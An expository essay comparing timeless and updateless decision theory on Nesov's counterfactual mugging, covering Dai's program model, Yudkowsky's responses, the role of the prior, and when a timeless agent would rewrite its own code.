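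His argument for paying relies on problems the agent expects to face, but Nesov's version excludes such problems. A TDT agent may already have reason to pay if the deal can recur. Suppose the agent has just seen tails, but the same output will also govern its answer at a possible second meeting. The predictor has not yet tossed the second coin, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 at that meeting, at a cost of $100 now. The agent would pay if it thought the second meeting was more than about 2% likely. The LessWrong wiki attributes a similar argument to Yudkowsky and adds that paying also seems right under causal decision theory when the deal recurs. The conflict is therefore clearest when the deal happens only once and the agent had no warning.

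The problem also casts doubt on a claim Yudkowsky made the following month. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes TDT as reflectively consistent for problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes and on nothing else about its algorithm. Counterfactual mugging seems to be such a problem. The predictor considers only whether the agent would pay on tails, not how it reasons, unlike the being that pays only people who choose alphabetically. Yet a TDT agent that knew the deal was coming would prefer to run a rule that pays, so the claim needs at least one further restriction. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in the same post, where he mentions open problems and says that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of them.

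### What the graph leaves out

In 2012, Yudkowsky corrected a LessWrong contributor for describing TDT as severing a decision from the past. The contributor had been drawing causal graphs to find out why TDT seems to fail on this problem. In his first graph, arrows lead from the agent's decision algorithm to its real decision and to the decision that the predictor simulates. Another arrow leads to the simulated decision from a node that is always set to "tails", because the predictor always simulates what the agent would do on tails. The coin and the simulated decision determine whether the predictor pays.

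Most of these nodes only pass information along. Without them, the graph has two nodes, the coin and the decision algorithm, with an arrow from each to the money. An agent that uses this graph before the toss chooses to pay. After the announcement, the coin node can take only one value, and the algorithm can affect the money only by losing $100. This second graph accurately represents what the agent now believes, and the contributor could find nothing in it to suggest that refusing is a mistake.

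He concluded that updating causes the problem, because the agent's plan for what to do if it sees tails differs from what it prefers to do once it has seen tails. He also suspected that the graphs were the wrong tool. They record "tails" as a fact about the world, but they cannot represent that the agent has *learned* this and might have learned something else. He suggested graphs that would represent both the world and the agent's knowledge, but he only sketched them.

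Yet a TDT agent sometimes acts against what it has learned. In Parfit's hitchhiker, it pays the driver even after reaching town, because Yudkowsky's rule in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* is to recompute even known facts if they depend on the agent's output. The rescue depends on that output, but the coin toss does not. Whether TDT holds a fact fixed therefore depends on the fact's place in the graph, not on how certain the agent is of it or whether it concerns the past.

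A dilemma from the philosopher Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* shows how widely this rule applies. The dilemma, which Yudkowsky at first confused with Nesov's, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the large box is transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in it only if it expects the agent to take that box alone *whether it looks full or empty*, and it is wrong 1% of the time. An agent that always takes only the large box gets $990,000 on average. An agent that takes only the large box when it is full, but also takes the $1,000 when it is empty, gets $10,990 on average.

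Suppose an agent finds the large box empty. Leaving the $1,000 behind will not fill it. But the contents depend on a prediction of the agent's output, so Yudkowsky's rule, applied literally, has the agent recompute them, leave the $1,000, and get nothing. The same agent refuses to pay $100 in counterfactual mugging. Neither sacrifice would benefit the agent in its actual situation, and the cases differ only in where the observed fact appears in the graph.

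Some readers have doubted that TDT can treat the hitchhiker and the mugging differently. If the driver makes mistakes, even very rarely, a traveller who will not pay can still end up in town. Once that traveller conditions on being there, paying only loses $100, as it does after tails in the mugging. On this view, an agent should refuse in both cases if it conditions on its observations and pay in both if it does not. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion by not conditioning on facts that depend on the agent's output. His formula does not make this exemption explicit, so one has to read it into the phrase "rest of universe".

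*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), a LessWrong post by the researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes these problems differently. In some, an agent that ignores what it has learned does better in the situation it is in. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and its size depends on the agent's prior. A commenter replied that other possible selves receive the gain in both kinds of problem, and that the mugging differs because the agent facing the predictor exists whatever it chooses. This distinction matches Yudkowsky's quite closely when applied to the hitchhiker. A traveller who would refuse to pay would almost never have reached town, but an agent that refuses the predictor is just as likely to have seen tails.

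### Whether the agent might be the simulation

One way to make a TDT agent pay is to deny that it knows the coin landed tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor may find out what the agent would do by simulating it in detail and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. The simulation and the real agent would have the same experience, so an agent that hears "tails" should give some probability *s* to being the simulation, much as Neal suggests for Newcomb's problem.

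Suppose the agent cares about the real agent's money whichever of the two it is. If it is the simulation, paying earns the real agent $10,000. If it is real, paying loses $100. Paying is therefore worth

$10,000 × *s* − $100 × (1 − *s*)

which is $4,950 if the two possibilities are equally likely, and positive whenever *s* is above about 1%. TDT then recommends paying, without any change to its conditioning step, because the announcement no longer settles how the coin landed.

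This argument needs assumptions that Nesov's problem does not include. The simulation receives no money and may stop running a moment later, so if it is selfish, it has no obvious reason to enrich the real agent. Defenders reply that the two share an identity, and that the simulation should count the real agent's interests as its own. The argument also requires the predictor to tell a simulated agent something false about the real coin. Nesov describes the predictor as absolutely honest, and if its honesty extends to simulations, an agent that hears "tails" can conclude that it is real.

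Even if we grant both assumptions, the number of simulations can distort the result. Suppose the predictor instead asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average, so the agent should refuse. But if the predictor runs two simulations on heads, and the agent considers itself equally likely to be either simulation or the real agent, it thinks it is a simulation with probability 2/3. It then values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101, or $33, because it mistakenly counts a single prize twice, once for each simulation. The agent can avoid this error by keeping the probability of heads at 50% however many simulations the predictor runs, but it then needs a theory of how to divide probabilities among copies of itself, which TDT does not include.

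A more basic objection is that the answer now depends on how the predictor works. A predictor could prove from the agent's code that the agent would pay, without running anything that has the agent's experiences. The agent would then know that it was real, and TDT would recommend refusing, even though the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy were unchanged.

Participants in one LessWrong discussion extended this argument to a case where a bystander runs the simulation. The predictor runs none, but if the coin lands heads, the agent's friend Bill will create a simulated agent that hears the predictor's request. Bill has no influence on the predictor or the money, but his simulation gives the agent a reason to doubt that the coin landed tails, so by the reasoning above it should pay. One defender of the simulation argument rejected this conclusion and said that the simulation's choice should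 count only if it causes the predictor to pay. But a TDT agent considers what depends on its output, and the prediction depends on that output whether or not Bill's simulation has any influence. Under the simulation argument, then, a TDT agent pays some predictors but refuses others that offer exactly the same deal.

### Whether a different graph would help

Since TDT has no complete rules for drawing its graphs, one could also look for a graph on which a TDT agent pays. When Yudkowsky explained in August 2009 why the agent refuses to pay, another participant suggested that he had defined "this computation" too narrowly. If the decision node also covered sufficiently similar computations, it would include versions of the agent that had seen the coin land the other way. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was instead that the agent has already updated. It gives the other result a negligible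 probability, so its counterpart's choice there has almost no weight in the expected utility calculation.

*Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* (2010), a LessWrong thread, includes a game in which the predictor tosses a coin and has the agent play the prisoner's dilemma against the version of itself that would have existed had the coin landed the other way. The predictor knows what that version would have chosen. One participant first thought that TDT would defect because the other version is not real, but then accepted the correction that it would cooperate. The decision node determines what the other version does, and this affects the real agent's payoff through the predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the node also determines what the predictor expects, but after tails that expectation has no effect on the real agent's payoff.

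Nesov argued in the same thread that a suitable graph could lead a TDT agent to make any decision an updateless agent would, including paying in counterfactual mugging. He added that TDT does not produce such a graph naturally, so someone has to add the extra dependence from outside. When another participant asked to see the graph, the reply was that it could not represent only what is real, but could represent what the agent cares about, with the counterfactual world explicitly included.

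Such a graph might contain two sums of money, one for the world where the coin landed heads and one for the world where it landed tails, and the agent values their average. Hearing "tails" then only tells the agent which world it is in. Setting the decision node to "pay" adds $10,000 to the heads sum and takes $100 from the tails sum, so the average rises by $4,950. The agent therefore pays, even though it has conditioned on everything it knows.

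However, the agent in this graph has different values from the agent in Nesov's problem, because it values money in a world it believes does not exist. A participant in the thread objected that changing an agent's utility function can make any decision theory imitate another, so the result reveals little about TDT. The reply was that a natural enough translation between the theories would still show how much each can express. The objector asked for a natural translation that makes TDT pay, and nobody in the thread produced one.

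Two months later, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) asked for a yes or no. The first reply called TDT "underspecified" and reported that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, while others were sceptical. Another participant argued for paying by comparing the agent's earlier and later selves. If the agent pays, the earlier self expects $4,950 and the later self expects −$100, while both expect nothing if it refuses. This participant thought it would be odd if the passage of time stopped a "timeless" agent from winning. But the formula in *Ingredients* uses only the probabilities the agent has when it decides, and does not add up the expectations of earlier and later selves.

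The LessWrong wiki still lists TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. That is fair insofar as nobody has written down the whole theory, but the missing parts do not seem to matter much here. Under the published formula, the agent refuses to pay if it cares only about money that someone actually receives, knows that the coin landed tails, and cannot influence the coin through its output. Making it pay requires changing either what it cares about or what it conditions on, and Dai's proposal of August 2009 changes the latter.

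## The updateless answer, 2009 to 2010

Dai's proposal leaves out TDT's step of conditioning on the agent's observations. Nesov had been arguing for this on LessWrong for months, and wrote that he had built counterfactual mugging to show where it works well. Dai gave Nesov credit for the solution and claimed only to have made it easier to understand. Dai had posted a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001, but at the time he thought it was so alien that probably nobody could reason that way. His August 2009 version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, was an algorithm that people came to call updateless decision theory (UDT).

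### The world as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The choice matters because other programs use S as a subroutine, which means they run it as one of their steps and continue with its output. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X continues with Y. So does any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S, such as a predictor's model of the agent. These logical links serve the same purpose as the logical decision node in TDT.

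On this view, the physical universe is also a program, and it calls S wherever the agent makes a decision. The agent doesn't know which program describes its universe, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The designer also gives it a utility function over the ways these programs might run. In simple cases, the utility function amounts to a fixed weight for each program and a separate utility for what happens in it.

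McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule out formally. In slightly simplified notation, the value of returning Y on input X is

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

- *E* is a list of execution histories, one for each program. An execution history is a full record of how a program runs.
- *U*(*E*) is how much the agent wants the programs to run that way. The weights of the programs enter here.
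- *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*.

The agent returns the output with the highest total. It needs the probabilities *M* because it can't always work out what a complicated program will do. Dai says they come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose design he leaves as an open problem. Yudkowsky similarly had no method for assigning probabilities to the unknown outputs in his graphs.

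The formula never revises the weights. The input only identifies which calls to S the output will answer. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't depend on that output in any other way, it adds the same amount to every candidate output's total, so the agent can ignore it when comparing outputs. Setting the program's weight to zero and scaling up the others, as conditioning does, would also leave the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies every difference between the totals by the same factor. Conditioning changes the decision only when it removes a program that does depend on the output.

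### Counterfactual mugging, line by line

Dai models counterfactual mugging as a short Python program. With the coin faces swapped to match Nesov's version and some names shortened, it reads:

```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
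```

The agent cares about two runs of this program, one for heads and one for tails, and gives each a weight of 0.5. It has $100 at the start of both runs, so it can pay.

In the tails run, the program calls S with the input "tails". If S returns "pay", the balance falls to $0. In the heads run, the program calls the predictor instead of calling S directly, and the predictor works out what S would return on "tails". If the answer is "pay", the balance rises to $10,100. In either run, any other answer leaves the balance at $100.

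Suppose S has just received the input "tails" and the predictor is perfect. Returning "pay" is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. Returning "refuse" is worth $100 in both runs. The difference is $4,950, the same figure a TDT agent calculates before the toss, but the UDT agent still calculates it after hearing the result, so it pays.

An agent that conditioned on "tails" would ignore the heads run, compare paying $0 with paying $100, and refuse. But the heads run also depends on the output, because the predictor's answer in that run is whatever S returns on "tails".

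The algorithm never calculates how likely heads is after the announcement. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post concluded that the theory no longer has a "posterior probability" of heads, only a measure of the importance of the situations the agent can affect. This makes the weights hard to interpret, because they look like ordinary uncertainty about the coin before the toss, but afterwards half the weight stays on a run that the agent has every reason to think never happened.

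Dai presents the weights as part of the agent's preferences, so the objection to the specially built TDT graph, that one can get any answer by changing what an agent values, has some force here too. But the heads world is already on Dai's list, so nobody has to add it afterwards to get the desired answer. It is there because the agent once thought it as likely as tails, and the algorithm has no step that would remove it.

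### Learning without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent can learn without ever revising its weights. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. If the ball is red, the agent scores the base-2 logarithm of that probability, and if it is white, the logarithm of one minus that probability. A perfect prediction scores zero, and a confident mistake scores far below zero. The agent gives equal weight to all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, and its input is the list of colours drawn so far.

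Suppose the first ball is red. The program uses the agent's answer to the input "red" only in the half of the orders that begin with a red ball. In 4/9 of those, the second ball is also red. If the agent answers *x*, that answer contributes

0.5 × [4/9 × log₂ *x* + 5/9 × log₂(1 − *x*)]

to its average score. This is highest when *x* = 4/9. The orders that begin with white still have their full weight, but they add the same amount whatever *x* is, and the factor of 0.5 doesn't move the maximum. An agent that conditioned on the first draw would also answer 4/9.

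In Dai's sample run, the agent first assigns red a probability of 0.5. It lowers this to 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, then raises it when white balls appear. Once all five red balls have been drawn, it assigns red a probability of 0. Its total score is −7.98, whereas an agent that answered 0.5 every time would score −10.

The gum problem works similarly, although TDT's solution to it relies on conditioning. Suppose that a craving for gum is a sure sign of the dangerous gene and is part of the agent's input. Then the agent has the gene in every program that calls S with "craving". The updateless agent therefore compares the same two risks as a TDT agent that notices the craving, and it also chews.

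A lesion that influences the choice without appearing in the input is a harder case. The LessWrong contributor AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that such a lesion must already have determined part of the agent's code. On this account, UDT discards that code and chooses afresh, so it ignores the correlation and smokes. A reader who otherwise praised the explanation said that reframing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

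AlephNeil also says that ordinary conditioning is good enough if a game contains only chance events and moves by one player who forgets nothing. The player can then condition at each point and work backwards from the end, as in the urn case. Conditioning can fail if the player may return to a situation without remembering having been there, or if something in the game, such as Nesov's predictor, responds to the player's strategy before the player has carried it out.

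### From outputs to policies

For the urn, Dai also suggested a brute-force search over whole policies: generate many random functions from histories to predictions, and keep the one with the best average score. But the algorithm he had written down chose the best output only for the one input it had received. Dai assumed that these choices would together form the best policy, because the agent accounts for the logical links between its choices in different situations.

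In February 2010 he published an apparent counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs, say 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B without communicating. They do well only if they choose different letters.

The agent that receives 1 has to estimate what its own algorithm returns on 2. If it expects the other agent to choose the same letter it does, either letter fails. If it treats the other agent's choice as a coin toss, each letter succeeds half the time. A and B are tied in both cases, and if the agents break ties alphabetically, both choose A and fail.

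Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, compares policies instead. There are four here, and two of them succeed: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". These are also tied, but the comparison doesn't use the input, so both agents break the tie the same way and settle on the same policy. The agent that received 1 then chooses A, and the other chooses B. In McAllister's notation, the value of a policy *f* is

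EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input. When an input arrives, it only has to look up the best policy's response.

Participants in a later discussion disagreed about whether the 2009 algorithm had failed. One showed that the algorithm would succeed if its mathematical intuition assigned suitable probabilities to the other agent's choice. Nesov objected that the intuition should be a general procedure, and that picking its results to fit a particular game explains nothing.

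LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the first version can lose money. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent thinks its counterpart will choose $20 with probability *r*, regardless of what the agent chooses. Choosing $20 is worth $20 × *r* and choosing $10 is worth $10 × (1 − *r*), so the agent takes $10 if *r* is below 1/3. UDT1.1 compares whole policies and always takes $20.

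The improvement makes the calculation much larger. In a game of ten rounds with two possible observations and two possible acts in each round, the agent may have to act after any of 2,046 sequences of observations, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to compare.

Counterfactual mugging doesn't need the improvement. The payoffs depend on what S returns for just one input, "tails", so choosing the best output is the same as choosing the best policy. Either version of UDT is enough to show how it differs from TDT on this problem:

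| | What the agent chooses | Probabilities or weights it uses | After hearing "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An act | Those it has after the observation | Refuses |
| UDT, 2009 | An output for the input received | Those it had before any observation | Pays |
| UDT1.1, 2010 | A complete policy | Those it had before any observation | Pays |

The policy version is more relevant to which rule an agent would want to run, because a rule fixes the response to every input at once. An agent that fails to coordinate with itself has a reason to replace its rule even if it never updates.

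### Yudkowsky's reaction

Yudkowsky began his reply to Dai's post with "Congratulations". He said that treating a decision as the output of a logical program was the key insight behind his own theory. Dai was surprised, since he had spent days polishing the post, expecting to have to defend it fiercely. Dai had come to the idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that were true, Dai wrote, a decision could have only logical consequences.

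At first Yudkowsky missed the more radical part of Dai's proposal, which was that the algorithm doesn't update. He objected that an agent no longer gives heads a probability of 0.5 once it has seen the coin, and said that counterfactual mugging lay outside the class of problems TDT covered. After Dai corrected him, Yudkowsky thought there might be an argument that any agent expecting to face such problems must adopt the updateless rule. He wrote that "we may have to accept it" unless someone found an even simpler algorithm that behaved the same way.

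He still called it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", and illustrated why with a case about copies. Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, you wake in a red room. On heads, they create one copy of you in a red room and a googolplex of copies, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, in green rooms. Suppose you wake and see red. If you think of yourself as a random member of whichever group exists, this is overwhelming evidence for tails, because if the coin had landed heads, almost every copy would see green.

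A UDT agent behaves as if heads and tails were still equally likely, because the heads program and the tails program each call it once with the input "red" and have equal weight. Suppose each person in a red room can accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The agent values accepting at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so it accepts.

Yudkowsky saw two ways to interpret this. The first is to adopt the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours worlds with more observers, so that the vast number of copies on heads exactly offsets the tiny chance of being the one who sees red. The second is to stop drawing conclusions about the world from one's own existence. He found neither clearly right.

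He also listed four things that someone still had to check:

- whether the rule works when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi, so that one of the two worlds is logically impossible
- whether it extends to uncertain causes by Pearl's method of separating a deterministic mechanism from independent chance
- whether it has consequences even more startling than those already found
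- how to define formally when a decision correlates with that of a copy in a world that an ordinary reasoner would rule out.

Dai was just as cautious. When Yudkowsky credited him with finding a reflectively consistent algorithm, Dai replied that he hadn't found one yet, because the proposal still had "huge gaps". He had little idea how to handle logical uncertainty systematically, or whether maximising expected utility makes sense under it.

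### Joining UDT to TDT's graphs

Later that August, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky sketched how the two theories might fit together. The agent would have a set of possible universes with weights that it never updates, and a causal graph for each universe. To evaluate an act, it would find every instance of its computation that has received exactly the same input, including instances that a predictor only imagines. It would set the logical decision node to that act in every graph, work out what follows in each, and average the results using the fixed weights. In the notation used for TDT, with *w*(*u*) for the weight of universe *u*, this is:

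argmax over A of Σ *w*(*u*) × Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation, on this input, yields A □→ O | *u*)

The first sum runs over the universes and the second over the outcomes. Counterfactual mugging has two graphs, each with a weight of 0.5. Setting the node to "pay" costs $100 in the tails graph, but in the heads graph it changes the prediction and brings in $10,000. The combined agent evaluates acts by intervention, as TDT does, but it pays. So the two theories disagree about this problem because TDT first conditions on the agent's observations, and they would still disagree if they used the same graphs.

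Dai wasn't sure that UDT needed graphs. If the agent has the program for its world, it can substitute each possible output for the call to S and see what happens. Yudkowsky answered that the graphs split Dai's mathematical intuition into two tasks, finding the right graph and working out the consequences of an intervention. Nobody knew how to do the first in general, but Pearl had already shown how to do the second. Yudkowsky accepted that the graphs might be unnecessary for an agent that could run the whole universe, apart from itself, as a program. But a real computer is part of its universe. Its transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on their surroundings, and the agent can't calculate all their states before it has finished calculating.

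Dai never adopted the merger as his view. LessWrong's entry on UDT compares UDT's treatment of consequences to that of evidential decision theory, whereas TDT's is closer to that of causal decision theory. The entry quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, recalling that Dai was holding out for an approach based on conditioning under logical uncertainty. This approach would still be updateless, because the agent would condition on its choice of output or policy but not on its observations.

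### How the answer depends on the prior

A UDT agent's advice is only as good as its weights, and no later evidence can correct them. For example, No-mega, the second predictor suggested under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first predictor.

In Dai's framework, No-mega is a third run on the agent's list. It has weight *p*, and in it the program calls the predictor and adds $10,000 if S would return "refuse" on "tails". The two coin runs share the remaining weight, so the threshold is the same as for an agent that plans in advance: paying is best only if *p* is below about 0.331. (One commenter under Nesov's post got 9/29, or about 0.310, by setting the loss at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

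Suppose the first predictor has arrived, the coin has landed tails, and No-mega has not appeared. A UDT agent that started with *p* = 0.1 still values paying at 0.9 × $4,950 = $4,455 and refusing at 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000, so it pays. One that started with *p* = 0.5 values paying at $2,475 and refusing at $5,000, so it refuses. Both agents have seen the same things and know which predictor they are dealing with, so gathering more evidence about the predictor will never lead them to agree. Two TDT agents would both refuse, whatever their original values of *p*.

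The same commenter had first thought that this left UDT without a sensible answer. The agent could use a prior from before it knew which predictor it would meet, which seemed "obviously wrong", or it could use everything it knows, including the result of the toss, and refuse. The commenter accepted the first option after realising that No-mega's payment depends on what the agent would do, even if the first predictor never appears. That explains why *p* matters but doesn't determine what its value should be.

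Ordinary threats raise the same question without any superhuman predictor. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Revenge would now only cost her more, so under standard game theory she should let it go. A UDT agent in her place considers how often people steal from someone who is known to take revenge. Suppose the theft costs her $20 and revenge would cost a further $100. If Bob is sure to steal from a forgiving Alice, but steals from a vengeful one with probability *b*, forgiveness costs her $20 and vengeance costs $120 × *b* on average. Vengeance is better if *b* is below 1/6, so Alice should carry out the threat if her estimate of *b* before the theft was below that, even though the theft suggests that her estimate was too low.

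UDT does not specify which prior the agent should start from. One participant in the 2009 discussion took all the probabilities from what the agent's creator believed when creating it. Dai suggested that a general theory should by default cover all mathematical structures, but this requires a way to weigh them, which he considered an unsolved problem. A TDT agent that rewrites itself has a more definite starting point, since it can use the probabilities it has when it does so.

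## What a timeless agent would rewrite itself into

For a program that can edit its own code, rewriting itself is one more act to choose or decline. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on can in principle modify itself if its actuators are versatile enough, and they ask whether it would want to. A TDT agent can answer with its usual procedure. It lists the programs it could install, works out what would follow from installing each, and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

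Shortly after Yudkowsky published the ingredients of TDT, Nesov remarked on LessWrong that TDT agents could rewrite themselves into something more updateless, for the same reason that a causal agent moves towards TDT. Neither of them worked out the numbers for counterfactual mugging, but these can be derived from Yudkowsky's formula and the payoffs of the deal.

### The calculation

Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the predictor will toss its coin on Tuesday and announce the result on Wednesday. The agent gives tails a probability of 0.5, and for now it can install a new program for free. It considers only programs that pursue its own goal, which is money, because a program with a different goal would probably earn less. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2008 paper in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro called preserving one's goals a fundamental drive.

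The agent first has to forecast what it will do if it keeps its code. It will still be running TDT on Wednesday, and if the coin lands tails, it will condition on that fact and refuse to pay. Resolving on Monday to pay would not help, because TDT's formula has no term for earlier resolutions. If the agent instead installs another program, the predictor's forecast depends on what that program would do when given the input "tails".

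| Program running after Monday | On hearing "tails" | Payoff on tails | Payoff on heads | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT, unchanged | Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| TDT with an added clause for this deal | Pays | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| A program that gives $100 to anyone who asks | Pays | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950, less whatever other people ask for |
| A program that follows the best policy by Monday's beliefs | Pays | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |

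The added clause and the general program do equally well here because the agent has heard of only one deal. Suppose instead that it might meet any of a thousand different deals with these stakes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up. A clause for one of them gains about 50 cents on average, so it isn't worth writing if it costs a dollar. A general program covers all thousand and gains $495 on average.

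*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 LessWrong post, calls the general version a "meta-commitment". The agent commits to act in every problem as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, had it known about that problem in time. If the agent started with theory X, the post calls its successor "Son of X".

For a TDT agent, the successor follows the policy *f* that solves

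argmax over *f* of Σ P(*u* | *K*) × EU(*f* in *u*)

- *K* is everything the agent knows when it rewrites itself.
- *u* is a way the world might be, and P(*u* | *K*) is its probability given *K*.
- EU(*f* in *u*) is the expected utility of following *f* if the world is that way, worked out by intervention as in TDT.

This has the same form as Yudkowsky's rule for combining UDT with his causal graphs, except that the fixed weights are the agent's own probabilities at the time it rewrites itself.

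### When the agent would keep its code

The agent would pay anything less than $4,950 for the rewrite if it were sure the deal was coming. But it may think the deal unlikely, and rewriting may be costly. LessWrong's entry on UDT notes that dynamically inconsistent AI systems have an incentive to modify themselves and calls such modification "inherently risky".

Suppose the rewrite takes $10 worth of computing time and has a one in a million chance of introducing an error that would lose the agent $50 million. The expected cost is $60. If the predictor will make its offer with probability *q*, the agent rewrites itself only if *q* × $4,950 is more than $60, or *q* is above about 1.2%. An agent that expects no such offer remains a TDT agent, even though it could work out that it would refuse one.

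The agent may also have an easier way to bind itself than rewriting itself. If it knew about the deal in advance, it could sign the $1,000 forfeit contract that Nesov's version rules out. A rewrite is more useful when the agent cannot describe the deals in advance or nobody is available to enforce a contract.

Humans cannot edit themselves so cleanly, but they can still benefit from a partial change. A commenter on a 2010 LessWrong post about self-modification imagined an agent that gradually installs stronger internal commitments, since even a commitment that might fail is better than none. If a resolution to pay would hold with probability *r*, and the predictor can foresee whether it would, the resolution is worth *r* × $4,950, so one that would hold a fifth of the time is worth $990.

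Finally, the agent might care which rule it runs. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Dai considers whether people might keep an "irrational" decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien, but he leaves the question open. For a TDT agent, such a preference would be one more term in its utility function. If the agent valued remaining a TDT agent at $5,000, it would not change even if it were certain to face one counterfactual mugging.

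### The beliefs that the successor keeps

The calculation used a probability of 0.5 because the agent knew nothing about the coin. If the agent already has some evidence when it rewrites itself, and gives tails a probability of *p*, it binds itself to pay only if (1 − *p*) × $10,000 exceeds *p* × $100. This requires *p* to be below 100/101, or about 0.990, which is the same threshold as for a policy of paying.

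| Probability of tails at the rewrite | Value of binding itself to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.9 | $910 |
| 0.98 | $102 |
| 0.99 | $1 |
| 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| 1 | −$100 |

For example, a witness who is right 90% of the time might tell the agent that the coin landed tails. If the predictor bases its forecast on an agent that has heard this witness, binding is still worth $910. The successor then pays on Wednesday even though it is now certain of tails, because it ranks policies by the 0.9 probability of tails it started with. A TDT agent whose evidence had already raised *p* to 0.995 would not commit its successor to this deal, and the successor would refuse to pay. A UDT agent with a prior of 0.5 pays in every row of the table.

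The rewritten agent is therefore updateless only about what it learns after the rewrite. In the same 2024 comment, Dai describes this option as becoming "updateless with respect to the prior you have" when you modify yourself. In *Disentangling four motivations*, the successor's commitments likewise depend on what the original theory would have endorsed at the time of the rewrite.

The successor can still learn from later observations, as Dai's urn-drawing agent did. The agent had already conditioned on thousands of observations before Monday, but this usually makes no difference, because most of the worlds it has ruled out contain no predictor who cares what it does. The successor will rarely act differently from a UDT agent with an older prior, except in deals that the agent already knows it has lost.

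The date of the rewrite can matter in other ways. No-mega, the second predictor, gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first one. Suppose that on Monday the agent thinks it equally likely to meet either predictor, and that the first would announce itself before tossing its coin. If the agent keeps its code and the first predictor appears on Tuesday, the agent will bind itself to pay, since it will then know that No-mega isn't coming. On Monday, this plan is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. A program that always refuses the first predictor is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, provided No-mega takes account of what the agent would do after such an announcement. So on Monday the agent would pay up to $2,525 to stop itself from making Tuesday's commitment. Two agents with the same goals and observations could then give the first predictor different answers because one rewrote itself a day before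 the other.

### Before the toss, after it, and after the announcement

To see how much timing matters in the original deal, suppose the agent gets only one chance to rewrite itself and the predictor examines it on Tuesday, just after the toss. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for a causal agent.

| When the chance comes | Probability of tails | Value of binding to a TDT agent | Value of binding to a causal agent |
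|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the toss and the prediction | 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Tuesday, after both but before the announcement | 0.5 | $4,950 | −$50 |
| Wednesday, after the announcement of tails | 1 | −$100 | −$100 |

By Tuesday evening the coin has landed and the prediction has been made, but the TDT agent still values the change exactly as it did on Monday. Its formula uses the probability of tails, which remains 0.5 until the agent learns something about the result. The prediction still depends on what the agent will do, and hence on Tuesday evening's output.

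The coin could even be replaced by a mathematical fact. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post from 2012, considers a deal that depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. Someone who must write the agent's algorithm before they can calculate the digit, and who gives each answer a 50% chance, probably wants the algorithm to pay later even if it sees a proof that it has lost. Someone who can calculate the digit first would have no reason to bind the algorithm to pay if it loses.

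By Wednesday the TDT agent knows the result. Rewriting itself so that it is bound to pay would cost $100 and gain it nothing, just as paying directly would, so it refuses to do either. The option to rewrite itself therefore doesn't resolve the conflict.

If a timeless agent expects to meet more such predictors, it would still rewrite itself to pay on tails for every coin whose result it does not yet know, but not for the toss it has just lost. The rewritten agent would treat two otherwise identical requests differently because it learned one result before the rewrite and the other afterwards.

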